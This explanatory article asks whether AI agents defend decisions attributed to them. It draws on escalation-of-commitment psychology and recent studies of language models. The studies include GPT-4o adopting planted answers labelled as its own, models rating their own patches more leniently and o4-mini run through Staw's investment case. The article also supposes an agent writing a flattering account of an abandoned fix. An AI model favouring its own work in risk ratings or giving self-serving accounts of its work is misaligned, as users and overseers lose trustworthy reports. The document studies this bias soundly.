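# Does giving an AI agent ownership of past decisions make it defend them?

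## What it means for an AI agent to own a past decision

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of an earlier commitment to it. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s. One of the oldest explanations, self-justification theory, holds that people who chose a failing course put more into it than people who inherited it, because they want to prove their first choice right. An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools and reading the results. Agents now work for hours at a time, so they too face the consequences of their own bad decisions.

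Suppose an agent has spent four hours on a bug in a payroll program. Its fix changes how the program stores tax rates, and after eleven revisions the same two tests still fail. The agent can revise the fix again or discard it and start from a different diagnosis. Before it chooses, the operator tells it either that the work is its own or that a previous assistant did it. The code, test results and remaining budget are identical in both cases. If the agent chooses to keep revising more often when told the work is its own, ownership has affected its choice.

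Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, put search agents in nearly this position. They used a planted history, which is a record of earlier steps that experimenters write and place before the model. The history listed search steps that led nowhere. They introduced it with either "Here is the work you have done so far on this question" or "A previous assistant worked on this question before you", and checked whether the agent changed its approach.

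### How a model meets its past

A person can remember making a past decision, but a language model mostly has to read about it in its context, the text it is given before it writes its next words. That text includes the model's own earlier output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the context builds up in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model sends it a list of items, each with a role. Items with the "user" role are the person's turns, and items with the "assistant" role are the model's. When the model asks to run the tests, the program runs them, appends the output to the list and sends the whole list back. It also sends all the earlier messages and tool calls with each new user message. The roles are ranked, with the model's own turns last, so at least in principle a model should give its own earlier words less weight than anyone else's.

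Nothing in this arrangement ensures that a model wrote the turns attributed to it. A different model or an experimenter may have written them. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* states that "Earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude" (Claude is Anthropic's family of models) and shows developers how to write such messages themselves.

Long jobs add a further complication because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the program replaces it with a shorter list that stands in for the original. Anthropic calls this compaction. It also describes clearing out old tool results while keeping a record of the calls, and having the agent write notes and store them outside the conversation. Without notes of some kind, an agent carries nothing over when it starts again. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as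 writing that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

Four hours into the payroll bug, the agent may have only a summary of its first diagnosis, and the summary's wording affects whose diagnosis it appears to be. Codex's open-source code has included a preface that introduces such a summary as the work of another language model, even when the same model did the work. Some developers remove the history altogether. *AgentRewind* (2026) compares a "continue" strategy, in which the agent carries on with its rejected work still in the history, with a restart in a clean workspace and an empty history, which leaves the agent with no past decision to defend.

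### Four ways of conveying ownership

Experimenters have made a past decision "the model's own" in four different ways. The sample prompts below adapt each one to the payroll bug.

| Way | What makes the decision the model's own | Sample prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated ownership | The experimenter tells the model in words that it made the decision | "You chose this fix four hours ago. Should the work on it continue?" |
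| Ownership by position | The decision appears in the conversation as the model's own turn, whoever wrote it | "Should the work on the fix above continue?", after a model turn that contains the fix |
| Actual authorship | The model itself generated the decision; researchers call such output "on-policy" | "Fix the payroll bug", and once the model has done so, "Should the work on it continue?" |
| Personal stake | The model plays a character whose money, job or reputation depends on the decision | "You are an engineer whose promotion depends on this fix. Should the work on it continue?" |

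In real use, an agent that wrote a fix usually also sees it in its own turn, but an experiment can separate authorship from placement. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt format and the origin of the work separately, so that a model might rate its own patch in a user's message, or another model's patch in its own turn. When the prompt merely named an author for an insecure patch, average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They shifted much more when the model rated a patch it had generated in an earlier turn.

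Telling a model that it wrote something had little effect on ratings of code, but it strongly affected some models' answers to moral questions. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave models moral dilemmas with a seven-point answer scale, then planted an answer the model had not favoured. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, came to prefer the planted answer in 91% of trials when the prompt called it the model's own previous answer, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. In a smaller test, dropping the word "your" from the cue cut GPT-4o's rate from 80.6% to 13.3%. Newer models reacted less, and for GPT-5.4 the gap between "own" and "another AI" was only 5 percentage points.

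Actual authorship is the hardest of the four to imitate. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, read answers to the same 20 prompts by itself and by four other models. They measured the entropy of its next-word predictions, which is low when the model is confident and high when it is unsure. Entropy was clearly lowest on the model's own answers, even when they were placed in the user's turn, and the gap was widest when they were placed in the model's turn. The base version of Llama, which has had no chat training, showed almost no difference. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes disown turns that experimenters have inserted as theirs, and that some claim successful work more readily than failed work. A model that does not defend a planted decision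 might therefore still defend one it really made.

A personal stake adds motives beyond having made the decision. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, cast a model as a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades, held stock options in it, was going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay. A colleague with the same options and bills would also have reasons to keep funding the division, even without having made the original choice.

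### What counts as defending a decision

"Defending" covers at least four kinds of behaviour, and most experiments measure only one or two.

- Continuing to invest. Barkett and colleagues counted how much of a new $20 million went to the division that had received the first $10 million. Xiao and Yu recorded whether an agent ever switched to a productive line of search.
- Keeping an answer. The model answers a question, then gets a second chance, often with new advice or a counterargument, and the experimenter records whether it changes its mind.
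- Rating the work favourably. The model scores a patch or an action for correctness or risk, commonly from 0 to 10.
- Arguing for it. The model writes in the decision's favour, for instance by reporting to the user that the payroll diagnosis is sound.

An agent's rating of a past decision and its account of that decision can differ from what it does next, for quite ordinary reasons. The payroll agent might give its fix 3 out of 10, tell the user that the diagnosis looks weak, and still revise the fix a twelfth time because every alternative would take longer. Or it might drop the fix and write a flattering account of why it had been reasonable to try.

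Measures can also give different results because some are coarser than others. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) includes a test in which Jev, an AI decision model, faced a classic investment question with and without money already spent. Jev refused to invest in all 2,000 responses. But in the original version of the question, with "No" listed first, the average probability it assigned to investing rose from 1.00% without prior spending to 7.12% with it. Counting only Jev's decisions would have missed this increase.

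Wang and Koch found a different split, between adopting a position and keeping it. When a model had adopted the planted answer, they restated that answer and added an argument for the model's original view. GPT-4o kept about 24% of the answers it had adopted, and the rate was almost the same whether the prompt had credited the answer to the model, the user or another AI. The three groups aren't quite comparable, though. If GPT-4o accepted an answer even when it was credited to another AI, it was probably already inclined to accept that answer. That would also make it more likely to keep the answer, which could hide some real effect of ownership.

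### The comparison that isolates ownership

Let $Y$ be any one of these outcomes, scored so that a higher number means more defence. The ownership effect is the difference in its average:

$$\text{ownership effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{own}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{other}}$$

The decision, the evidence against it and the rest of the wording must stay the same whether the work is attributed to the agent or to a previous assistant. If the payroll agent keeps revising in 60 runs out of 100 when the work is its own, and in 45 out of 100 when a previous assistant did it, the ownership effect is the difference of 15 percentage points, which can't be calculated from the first rate alone.

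Several experiments vary who is credited with a past decision. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) presents a decision with evidence that it was wrong, credits the decision to either the model or an independent actor, and asks how strongly the model intends to change it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) does something similar with a model's answers. A model that could see its own first answer tended to stick with it, but this tendency disappeared when the experimenters told the model that the answer came from a different language model of similar size.

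It is hard to change who owns a decision while keeping everything else fixed. Barkett and colleagues told the executive who had made the first investment that its job depended on sound judgment, but put no such pressure on the successor who inherited the decision. A difference between the two could therefore come from ownership or from the pressure about its job. Xiao and Yu came much closer to changing only ownership, but they still called the record "work" in one version and "notes" in the other.

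Testing for a sunk cost effect requires a different comparison, in which the experimenter keeps the decision's owner the same and varies how much money, time or effort has already been invested. Neither effect implies the other. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B showed no sunk cost effect under any condition in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), but it might still favour its own decisions over other people's.

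Anchoring, the pull of whatever text came first, is easy to confuse with ownership because a model's earlier decision nearly always comes before the question about it. Khullar and colleagues checked for this in their multiple-choice tests. The model rates every option, picks one and rates them all again. The experimenters compare this with cases where they put a different option in the place of the model's choice. If any option's rating rises by the same amount when it appears there, the cause is anchoring. Only an extra rise for the option the model chose points to ownership.

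Ordinary persistence can look like loyalty to a past decision. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a benchmark whose tools stop working partway through, the model Qwen 3.6 27B kept calling a broken search function, each time with a new reason to try again (perhaps the file name had a numeric suffix). The model might have persisted just as much if another agent had started the search, and the episode includes no such comparison.

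### When continuing is the right choice

An ownership effect shows that a model treats past decisions it owns differently from those it doesn't. A separate rule, that only future costs and benefits count, determines whether it treats either kind correctly.

Say a company has spent $8 million on a product and needs $2 million more to finish it. A finished product earns $5 million if customers want it and nothing if they don't, and an abandoned one is worth nothing. Suppose first that the chance of success is 30%. The expected return is then $1.5 million, less than the $2 million it would cost to get it, so continuing is wrong: it turns an $8 million loss into an expected loss of $8.5 million. At a 70% chance the expected return is $3.5 million, and continuing is right. The company still expects to lose $6.5 million overall, but that beats losing $8 million. The break-even point is 40%, and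 it would be 40% if the company had spent $800 or $80 million. (If the $2 million could earn a profit elsewhere, continuing would have to beat that profit as well.)

The earlier spending matters indirectly because it has reduced the remaining cost to $2 million. Likewise, the payroll agent has good reason to keep a half-finished fix if the finished half saves work, but the hours already spent are not themselves a reason to keep it.

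A past choice may also carry information. Suppose the available evidence puts the chance of success at 30%, but whoever chose the product had seen market research that has since been lost, and is twice as likely to pick a product that will succeed as one that will fail. The choice then doubles the odds of success from 30:70 to 60:70, a probability of about 46%, which is above the break-even point and makes continuing the right decision. If the research is still available, the choice adds no information, and counting it as further evidence would be a mistake.

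Some ownership effects are defensible. If a model has good reason to think it chooses better than "a previous assistant" of unknown quality, it should trust its own past choice more, at least when it can no longer see the reasons for that choice. It therefore helps to describe the other decision-maker as a model of similar size and to show the model all the original evidence in both conditions. Differences in information can't easily explain any gap between the conditions that remains.

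## Why people defend their own decisions: theory and investment experiments

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they do. A smoker who wants a long life could end the conflict by quitting, but it is usually easier to decide that smoking isn't so dangerous. Decisions create dissonance too, because the rejected option nearly always has some advantages. Afterwards, people can reduce the discomfort by judging the chosen option more favorably and the rejected one less favorably.

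A year later Judson Mills asked a class of sixth-graders for their views on cheating, then gave them a test that they could pass only by cheating. He left them alone and filmed them with a hidden camera, and about half cheated. When he asked for their views again, the children who had cheated had become more lenient about it, and those who had resisted had become stricter.

The psychologist Elliot Aronson narrowed the theory. People hold many inconsistent beliefs without minding much, but Aronson argued that the discomfort is worst when the conflict threatens their view of themselves. Most people see themselves as competent and decent, so making a bad decision may well cause dissonance because it suggests they aren't competent.

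### From discomfort to further investment

The organisational psychologist Barry Staw applied dissonance theory to managers. Suppose a manager picks a project and it loses money. The belief "I am good at my job" now conflicts with "I picked a project that loses money". The manager can't undo the choice, but can play down the losses, blame the market, or put in more money to try to turn the project round. If the project recovers, the original choice will look right. Most dissonance experiments measure whether people change their opinions, for instance after writing an essay against their own view. Staw extended the theory by proposing that people would also spend money to make the old opinion come true.

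This predicts that only someone who chose a project and then saw it fail has a reason to invest more to justify the choice. Someone who inherited the project made no choice to justify, and someone whose project is doing well has no need to justify theirs.

Managers also have to justify their decisions to other people. *Pride before the fall* (Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues, 2017) found that overconfident people escalated more than others when their decisions were public, but not when they were private, and attributed this to concern for reputation. The concern may be well founded. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reported three preregistered experiments (their plans were filed in advance) with 3,888 people, and found that decision-makers who escalate are both trusted and trustworthy. A manager could therefore keep funding a bad project because backing out looks unreliable,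 without feeling any inner discomfort. Investment experiments rarely separate concern for reputation from inner discomfort, since an experimenter always reads the answers.

### Staw's two divisions

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to act as a financial officer of a company with $10 million to give to one of its two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students chose the division themselves, and the rest learned that another financial officer had already chosen it.

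The students then saw five years of results. In one version the division that had received the money returned to profit while the other kept declining, and in the other version the funded division sank further while its neighbour improved. Staw used the same figures both times and swapped the names of the divisions, so a student's choice could turn out well or badly whichever division it was. Finally, everyone divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Staw measured commitment as the amount that went to the division chosen the first time. (Barkett and colleagues gave their language models this same case, with the same sums.)

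Students who had made the first decision themselves gave the chosen division more of the new money than students who had not. Students also gave more after bad results than after good ones. Those who had both chosen the division and seen bad results gave the most, as self-justification theory predicts.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of each of these effects as partial eta-squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in allocations that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. Responsibility explained 5.7%, good or bad results 7.1%, and the combination of the two 2.3%. The theory depends most on the combination, because only that distinguishes people who invest to justify a failure from people who just like what they picked. It was the smallest of the effects,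 and its 90% confidence interval ran from 0.2% to 6.4%.

### Other reasons to keep investing

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so to someone already well behind, losing a bit more matters less than getting back to even. In the 1980s, Glen Whyte and others used this to explain escalation, in which people put more into a decision that is going badly.

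Take the unfinished product from the previous section, with $8 million spent, $2 million still to pay, a possible $5 million in earnings and a break-even chance of 40%. Now suppose that a loss of $x$ million feels like $-\sqrt{x}$ and a gain of $x$ million like $+\sqrt{x}$. For a manager who counts the $8 million as a loss, stopping means being down 8 for certain, while continuing means ending up down 5 or down 10. With a chance of success $p$, continuing feels better when

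$$-p\sqrt{5} - (1-p)\sqrt{10} > -\sqrt{8},$$

which holds once $p$ is above about 36%. A manager who starts counting from today faces a gain of 3 or a loss of 2, and would want $p$ to be above about 45%. If the real chance is 38%, the manager who feels $8 million down continues when they should stop. If it is 43%, the manager with the clean slate stops when they should continue.

This calculation doesn't depend on who chose the product. A successor who thinks of the $8 million as "our loss" would behave just like the original manager. Responsibility matters only if it changes the point from which people measure gains and losses, and an experiment's wording can shift that point by accident. Morgan and Hansen (2006), in *Escalating Commitment To Failing Financial Decisions*, removed the framing differences between conditions and found that prospect theory then predicted escalation better than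 self-justification did.

**Waste.** Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, thought people keep going with a failing project because stopping would mean admitting they had wasted money. They asked students to imagine being president of an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane radar couldn't detect. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor started selling a faster, cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the remaining money anyway. Other students read that the company had spent nothing yet and that an employee had suggested using its last $1 million of research funds on such a plane. Only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed.

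Arkes and Blumer then rewrote both stories to be about a company called Acme, with the reader as an outsider. Now 64% would finish the plane and 5% would start it. They took the drop from 85% to 64% in willingness to finish as a sign that personal involvement strengthens the sunk cost effect, but a similar test with ski trips found no effect of involvement, and they drew no firm conclusion. The case is weaker still because being president also made students more willing to start a plane when the company had spent nothing. The sunk cost effect, meaning the gap between finishing and starting, was 69 percentage points for the president and 58 for the outsider, so most of it was present without personal involvement.

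Some students answering the ski-trip questions may have picked the more expensive trip because they took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, rather than because they had already paid more for it. In the original version, students had paid $100 for one trip and $50 for another that they expected to enjoy more, and could go on only one. A little over half (33 of 61) picked the $100 trip. In the later version, students had won a free trip and could choose between the same two destinations. About half (44 of 86) still picked the more expensive one.

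Better evidence comes from a field experiment in which Arkes and Blumer randomly gave some buyers of theatre season tickets a discount. Those who paid the full $15 used an average of 4.11 tickets over the first five plays, compared with 3.32 for those who got $2 off and 3.29 for those who got $7 off. The difference disappeared in the second half of the season. All the buyers had chosen to buy a season ticket, so responsibility for the decision can't explain why the groups differed.

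Arkes and Blumer decided that cognitive dissonance added little, because people who keep putting money into a failing investment are usually miserable about it, whereas dissonance theory predicts that they will come to like it. But Arkes and Blumer did expect waste to bother people more when they had made the first investment themselves, so their explanation still gives personal responsibility some role.

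*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) suggests a simpler explanation. People who choose a division usually prefer it to the alternative, and may still prefer it after a bad year, whereas some people who are assigned a division would have chosen the other one. In two experiments, responsibility had no effect beyond that of preference. Participants who had not made the first choice but agreed with it reinvested about as much as those who had made it.

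These explanations are easier to tell apart when a project is succeeding than when it is failing, but many experiments study only failing projects.

| Explanation | After bad results | After good results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-justification | The person who chose invests more than the person who inherited | Little or no difference |
| Prospect theory | The person who chose invests more only if they alone count the earlier spending as a loss | No difference |
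| Avoiding waste | Both tend to continue, the person who chose perhaps somewhat more | No difference |
| Preference | The person who chose invests more | The person who chose invests more |

### The selection problem

Preference can produce a convincing responsibility effect even if making a choice doesn't change the person who makes it. Suppose half the participants like the consumer division and half like the industrial one. After bad results, everyone gives the failing division $11 million if they like it and $7 million if they don't.

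Suppose 100 people make the first choice themselves and all pick the division they like, so they give it $11 million on average. Another 100 people are assigned a division at random. Half of them like it, and the group gives $9 million on average. The experimenter attributes the $2 million difference to responsibility. But the 50 assigned people who like their division also give it $11 million, so the difference disappears when the experimenter compares only people who like their division.

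Random assignment doesn't prevent this. It makes the two groups of people alike, but only people in one group chose their division, so the match between person and division still differs.

In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same problem affects a family of dissonance studies called free-choice studies. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating typically goes up and the rejected one's goes down. Researchers had taken this as evidence that people justify their choices, but ratings are noisy. Someone might give two posters 5 out of 10 each when their settled opinion is closer to 6 for one and 4 for the other. They will probably choose the one they like more. Their second ratings are likely to be nearer 6 and 4, so the ratings spread apart with no change of mind. Chen and Risen found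 some of this spread even when participants gave both ratings before they chose, so the choice could not have caused it.

The same worry applies to Mills's study of schoolchildren. A child who was fairly relaxed about cheating might happen to give a strict answer the first time. That child would be more likely to cheat than other children who gave strict answers, and more likely to give a lenient answer when asked again.

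Adjusting for preferences measured beforehand helps only as far as the measure is accurate. Any remaining difference in preferences between people who made a decision and people who inherited one will look like an effect of having chosen.

### Repeating Staw's experiment

Dhanda and colleagues repeated Staw's experiment with 400 Americans recruited online in 2018, using the same case, sums and measure. The table gives the average amount, in millions of dollars, that went to the division chosen the first time.

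| | Participant made the first decision | Another officer made it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good results | 11.49 | 9.02 | 2.47 |
| Bad results | 8.41 | 6.99 | 1.42 |

Responsibility had about as large an effect as in 1976 (0.41 standard deviations, against 0.49 in the original). Results also had an effect, but in the opposite direction, with more money going to divisions that were doing well. The combination of responsibility and failure, which the theory depends on, had no detectable effect ($p = .27$).

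People who had chosen a division and seen it fail gave it $8.41 million of the $20 million and put most of the new money into the competing division. They still gave the failing division $1.42 million more than people who had inherited the choice. This difference bears directly on self-justification, but Dhanda and colleagues do not report it among the significant pairwise differences. Judging by their other comparisons, it is about two standard errors, which is suggestive but would not survive their correction for multiple comparisons.

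The responsibility effect fits preference better than self-justification, although Dhanda and colleagues interpret it as support for self-justification. People favoured their own choice at least as much when it had succeeded, and so needed no justification, as when it had failed. If people already liked the division they chose, there would be a gap in both the success and failure rows. The made-up example above, in which choosing has no effect on anyone, produces a gap of about the right size.

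Other studies give the original finding less support. Białek and colleagues (2021) repeated Staw's experiment with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising projects. Singer and Singer (1986) ran only the condition in which people had chosen the division and then received bad results. Some participants cut its funding and others split the money about evenly, with no escalation overall. The study had no group that inherited the decision, so it can't show whether there was an ownership effect. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) tested 257 undergraduates and found that responsibility and bad results both contribute to escalation, but that it can happen without either. If so, self-justification is at most one of several causes.

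Dhanda and colleagues also tested responsibility in a smaller decision. They asked 568 people to imagine waiting for a bus with a $10 bet on whether it would come soon. Participants had either started the bet themselves or taken it over from a friend, and rated how willing they were to continue. Responsibility had no significant effect ($p = .39$), although an earlier study in Hong Kong had found a large one (0.81 standard deviations).

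Participants did differ in how much regret they expected. Among those who would learn the outcome either way, people who had started the bet expected more regret if they continued and lost (7.3 against 6.1 on a scale from 0 to 10), and also if they pulled out and the bus then came (5.5 against 4.7). Responsibility increased expected regret, as a dissonance theorist would predict, but it did so for both choices, and people's willingness to continue hardly changed.

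### Poker for real money

Staw's case doesn't give the odds that a division will recover, so it can't show that anyone made a mistake, and its money is imaginary. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, addressed both problems with a simplified poker game that paid people according to how they played. They knew of hardly any earlier experiments on responsibility with real consequences. One of these promised participants raffle tickets in proportion to their profits but gave everyone the same number.

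In their first experiment, 51 people played 100 rounds against a computer, paying to reveal one shared card at a time or opting out. In half of the rounds, the computer had already paid for some of the cards. Participants were more likely to keep paying when they had made the earlier bets themselves, especially when they would probably lose. But the computer's bets were random, and people might reasonably distrust a hand that random bets had put them into.

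The second experiment, in which 49 people each played 150 rounds, dealt with this. Participants saw their own cards, the opponent's cards and three of the five shared cards. A first bet of 50 points revealed a fourth shared card. They could then opt out and keep 100 points, or bet those 100 on the last card and finish with 300 points for a win or nothing for a loss. If the chance of losing is $q$, betting again is worth $300(1-q)$ points on average, so the right choice was to bet when $q$ was below two thirds and opt out when it was above.

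In each round, either the participant or one of two advisers made the first bet. The adviser called "Random" bet half the time regardless of the cards, while "Maximize" bet only when the player was more likely to win or tie than to lose. Participants knew how both advisers worked. Before the game, they had also said whether they would bet on each of the 150 hands, which gave Doerflinger and colleagues a measure of preference for every hand, including those where an adviser would make the first bet.

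Participants' odds of betting again were 5.87 times as high after their own first bets as after Random's, and 1.67 times as high after Maximize's. If the chance of betting again after Random's bets were 50%, it would be about 85% after their own and 63% after Maximize's. After adjusting for preference, participants were still more likely to bet again after their own bets than after Maximize's, even though Maximize was the better player. A third experiment, with 80 people online, found smaller ratios of 2.69 for people's own bets and 1.45 for Maximize's when the game described outcomes as gains.

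Preference had its own effect in both experiments, but it did not account for the effect of responsibility as it had for Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. Doerflinger and colleagues conclude that the two effects add up. This is the best evidence that choosing matters in itself, though it does not fully solve the selection problem. Participants answered only yes or no when they went through the hands. Someone might say no to two hands, one that they nearly wanted to play and one that they would never touch. In the rounds where they make the first bet, they might change their mind about the first hand, but they will fold the second, so only the first can reach the second bet. In the random condition, both hands reach it. Adjusting for the "no" treats the two hands as equally unattractive, so some of the apparent effect of responsibility could still be preference that the yes-or-no question missed,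 and it is hard to say how much.

The poker results also don't look much like self-justification. In the second experiment, responsibility made people more willing to bet again by a similar factor whether their chances were good or bad. This lost them money with bad hands but helped with good ones, which people tended to fold too early, particularly when an adviser had started the hand. If people were justifying a failure, responsibility should have had a stronger effect when the hand had gone wrong. A general tendency to continue what one has started fits these results better.

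The third experiment also described the outcomes as losses for half of the participants, who started with 27,000 points and saw the total fall. These participants bet more, as prospect theory predicts. But when the hand was likely to lose, the loss wording mainly affected bets that an adviser had started, which narrowed the gap between people's own bets and assigned ones. Doerflinger and colleagues suspect that people were already betting on their own bad hands about as often as they ever would. Another possibility is that players who had placed the first bet already thought of it as money lost, in which case the wording would not have changed how they saw it. If so, prospect theory would explain part of the responsibility effect.

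Responsibility does not have an effect in every experiment with real money. Negrini and colleagues (2020) found none when participants decided whether to reinvest. Doerflinger and colleagues point out that participants in that study knew neither the cost of the first investment nor its chance of success when they made it, so they may not have felt that its outcome reflected on them.

Sleesman and colleagues combined the experiments available by 2012 in a meta-analysis. As Doerflinger and colleagues summarise it, preference for the first decision had a small effect on escalation, too small to explain the whole effect of responsibility. The meta-analysis also found no difference in escalation between experiments in which participants made the first decision and experiments that assigned it to them. That is surprising if responsibility works through the memory of having chosen. Perhaps people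 can put themselves into the role of a decision-maker well enough that being assigned a decision affects them as much as making it. The result could also mean that many of these experiments measure how people think a responsible manager ought to behave.

### Predictions for a system that may feel nothing

Taken literally, self-justification theory applies to a person who sees themselves as competent and feels uncomfortable when evidence suggests otherwise. Nobody knows whether a language model has such a self-image or such discomfort. If it doesn't, the theory predicts no ownership effect. But finding an effect would not show that the model feels discomfort, because it could have learned the behaviour from human writing, which has many examples of managers defending their failing projects. An effect that came from imitation should be strongest in scenarios that resemble those examples, such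 as Staw's company, and could be weak or absent when an agent is debugging a payroll program.

A model can prefer its own decisions without having any feelings about them. If it wrote a fix, it was in some sense already inclined towards that fix, and it will probably have the same inclination when it looks at the fix again. G. and Lindsey's finding that Llama was least uncertain when reading its own answers is consistent with this. If this is the full explanation, a model should favour decisions it actually made, but it should not favour a planted decision more because the prompt calls it the model's own.

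That prediction fails for at least one model. Wang and Koch gave GPT-4o answers it had not favoured, and it still adopted them far more often when the prompt presented them as its own. This result fits better with self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 as an alternative to dissonance. Bem argued that people often work out what they believe by looking at what they have done, much as an observer would. For example, someone who has signed a petition for safer driving concludes that they care about safe driving, and later agrees to put up a sign on their lawn. Arkes and Blumer doubted that this explains sunk costs in people, who are unlikely to keep funding a bad investment because they have concluded that they are the sort of person who funds it. The theory is more plausible for a language model, which has to learn about most of its past by reading. If the context states that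 the model chose a position, staying in character means holding that position, and this explanation does not require the model to feel any discomfort.

It is less clear whether prospect theory and the wish to avoid waste apply to AI agents. Both began as accounts of what people find painful, but a model could learn the same patterns of behavior from text, such as finishing a plane because it is already 90% complete. Either would make an agent sensitive to how the prompt describes the money already spent, but would give it little reason to care whether it or a previous assistant spent it. Concern for reputation would depend on whether the agent expects someone to judge it, so a line such as "your manager will review this decision" should affect its choice.

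An experiment on agents would help to separate these explanations if it varied how the earlier decision turned out as well as who made it, as Staw did. Suppose the payroll agent's fix has passed its tests, and the agent must choose between building the next feature on it and switching to a different design that looks equally good. If self-justification is the cause, it should no longer matter who wrote the fix, since there is no failure to make up for. If the agent is still more likely to build on the fix when it wrote it, and by about as much as when the tests were failing, then preference or self-perception is the more likely cause.

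## Investment scenarios: the model as decision-maker, successor or adviser

In August 2025, Barkett and colleagues gave Staw's experiment to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, varying both who had made the first investment and how it had turned out. They collected 6,500 responses across four studies. In Study 1, the model played either the executive who had made the original investment or a successor. In Study 2 it advised someone else, in Study 3 it shared the decision with another model, and in Study 4 it played an executive whose career and family finances depended on a failing division. Only Study 1 compares an owned decision with an inherited one. But o4-mini's behaviour changed much more in the later studies than it did with ownership, and those larger changes need other explanations.

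### Owner and successor

Barkett and colleagues tested o4-mini as the owner of an investment decision and as the successor to someone else who had made it. As the owner, the model itself read ten years of figures for a company's two divisions and gave one of them $10 million for research and development. The researchers then told it that five years had passed, reminded it of its choice and asked it to split another $20 million. As the successor, it played a newly hired executive whose predecessor had given the $10 million to one of the divisions. The table shows the average amount of the new money, in millions of dollars, that went to the division funded the first time, with 500 responses in each cell.

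| | o4-mini made the first decision | A predecessor made it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good results | 14.41 | 14.19 | 0.22 |
| Bad results | 4.65 | 5.18 | −0.53 |

After bad results, the owner gave the failing division about half a million dollars less than the successor did. Self-justification theory predicts that the owner will give more, as Staw's students did. After good results, the owner gave slightly more than the successor, but the difference was not significant ($p = .096$).

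The difference after bad results is only $0.53 million, but o4-mini's answers varied so little, with a standard deviation of about $1 million, that it comes to −0.54 standard deviations and resembles the human effect with its sign reversed. The effect sizes in Dhanda and colleagues' replication imply that human answers had a standard deviation of roughly $4.7 million, which would make the same difference about a tenth of a standard deviation. Running one prompt 500 times also differs from asking 500 people, because it gives a precise estimate of the model's average answer only for that wording. A slightly different wording could easily shift the average by more than half a million dollars.

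Results mattered far more than ownership. o4-mini gave a recovering division $9 million to $10 million more than a declining one, and the difference between good and bad results explained 89% of the variation in its answers, against 7% in Staw's experiment. Barkett and colleagues call this "rational divestment". It may be rational, but a model that simply followed the latest trend would answer the same way. An ownership effect could still have appeared in either direction, because the owner's allocations after bad results ranged from nothing to $8 million.

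### What else the responsibility prompt changed

Staw made his students feel responsible by having them write their names on every page of the case. Barkett and colleagues replaced this with the warning about the owner's job, which the successor never received, and added that senior management was watching the owner's performance closely. The two roles also differed in other ways.

| | Owner | Successor | Effect on the owner's figure, relative to the successor's |
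| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job security | Depends on sound judgment | No threat | Lower if the threat makes the model cautious, higher if it makes the model defend its record |
| Earlier leadership | No criticism | Management was unhappy with it, and hired the successor for that reason | Higher, since the successor has an extra reason to change course |
| Funded division | The model's own pick | Random | Higher, if the model still prefers its pick |
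| Earlier work on the case | Has already analysed the figures and committed money | None | Unclear |

The threat to the owner's job could well explain the reversed result. Telling the owner that it needs sound judgment to stay employed is close to telling it to be careful, and after five bad years the careful choice is to cut the division's funding. Giving the successor the same warning would be an easy way to test this.

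Criticism of the earlier leadership and the model's own preference for a division should both have pushed towards a higher figure for the owner. If they had any effect, they offset part of whatever made the owner stricter. The size of that offset is hard to estimate, partly because the averages combine the two divisions. For example, if o4-mini nearly always picked Consumer Products for its first investment, the owner and the successor were mostly judging different divisions.

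### An adviser voting on someone else's plan

In Study 2, o4-mini played a financial consultant. Barkett and colleagues told it that the company's financial vice-president had made the 1967 investment without its involvement, and showed it the next five years of results. The vice-president then asked for its opinion of a plan for the new $20 million. The plan was either to reinvest in the same division or to switch to the other one. The table shows how often o4-mini supported each plan, out of 500 responses per cell.

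| | Plan to reinvest | Plan to switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good results | 5.6% | 85.8% |
| Bad results | 0.0% | 12.6% |

After bad results, the adviser never backed reinvestment, but it also rejected the switch in 437 of 500 cases. Because it turned down nearly every proposal, its refusal to reinvest is little evidence that it was trying to avoid further losses. More oddly, it readily supported moving money out of a recovering division and almost never agreed to put more in, although the same model in Study 1 gave such a division over $14 million of the $20 million. Barkett and colleagues offer no explanation. The adviser may have been trying to balance the two divisions, or the study may have misclassified its replies.

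Barkett and colleagues write that the model, acting as adviser, "supported escalation" in 26% of cases, but that figure counts its approval of plans to switch as well as plans to reinvest. It supported 28 of the 1,000 plans to reinvest.

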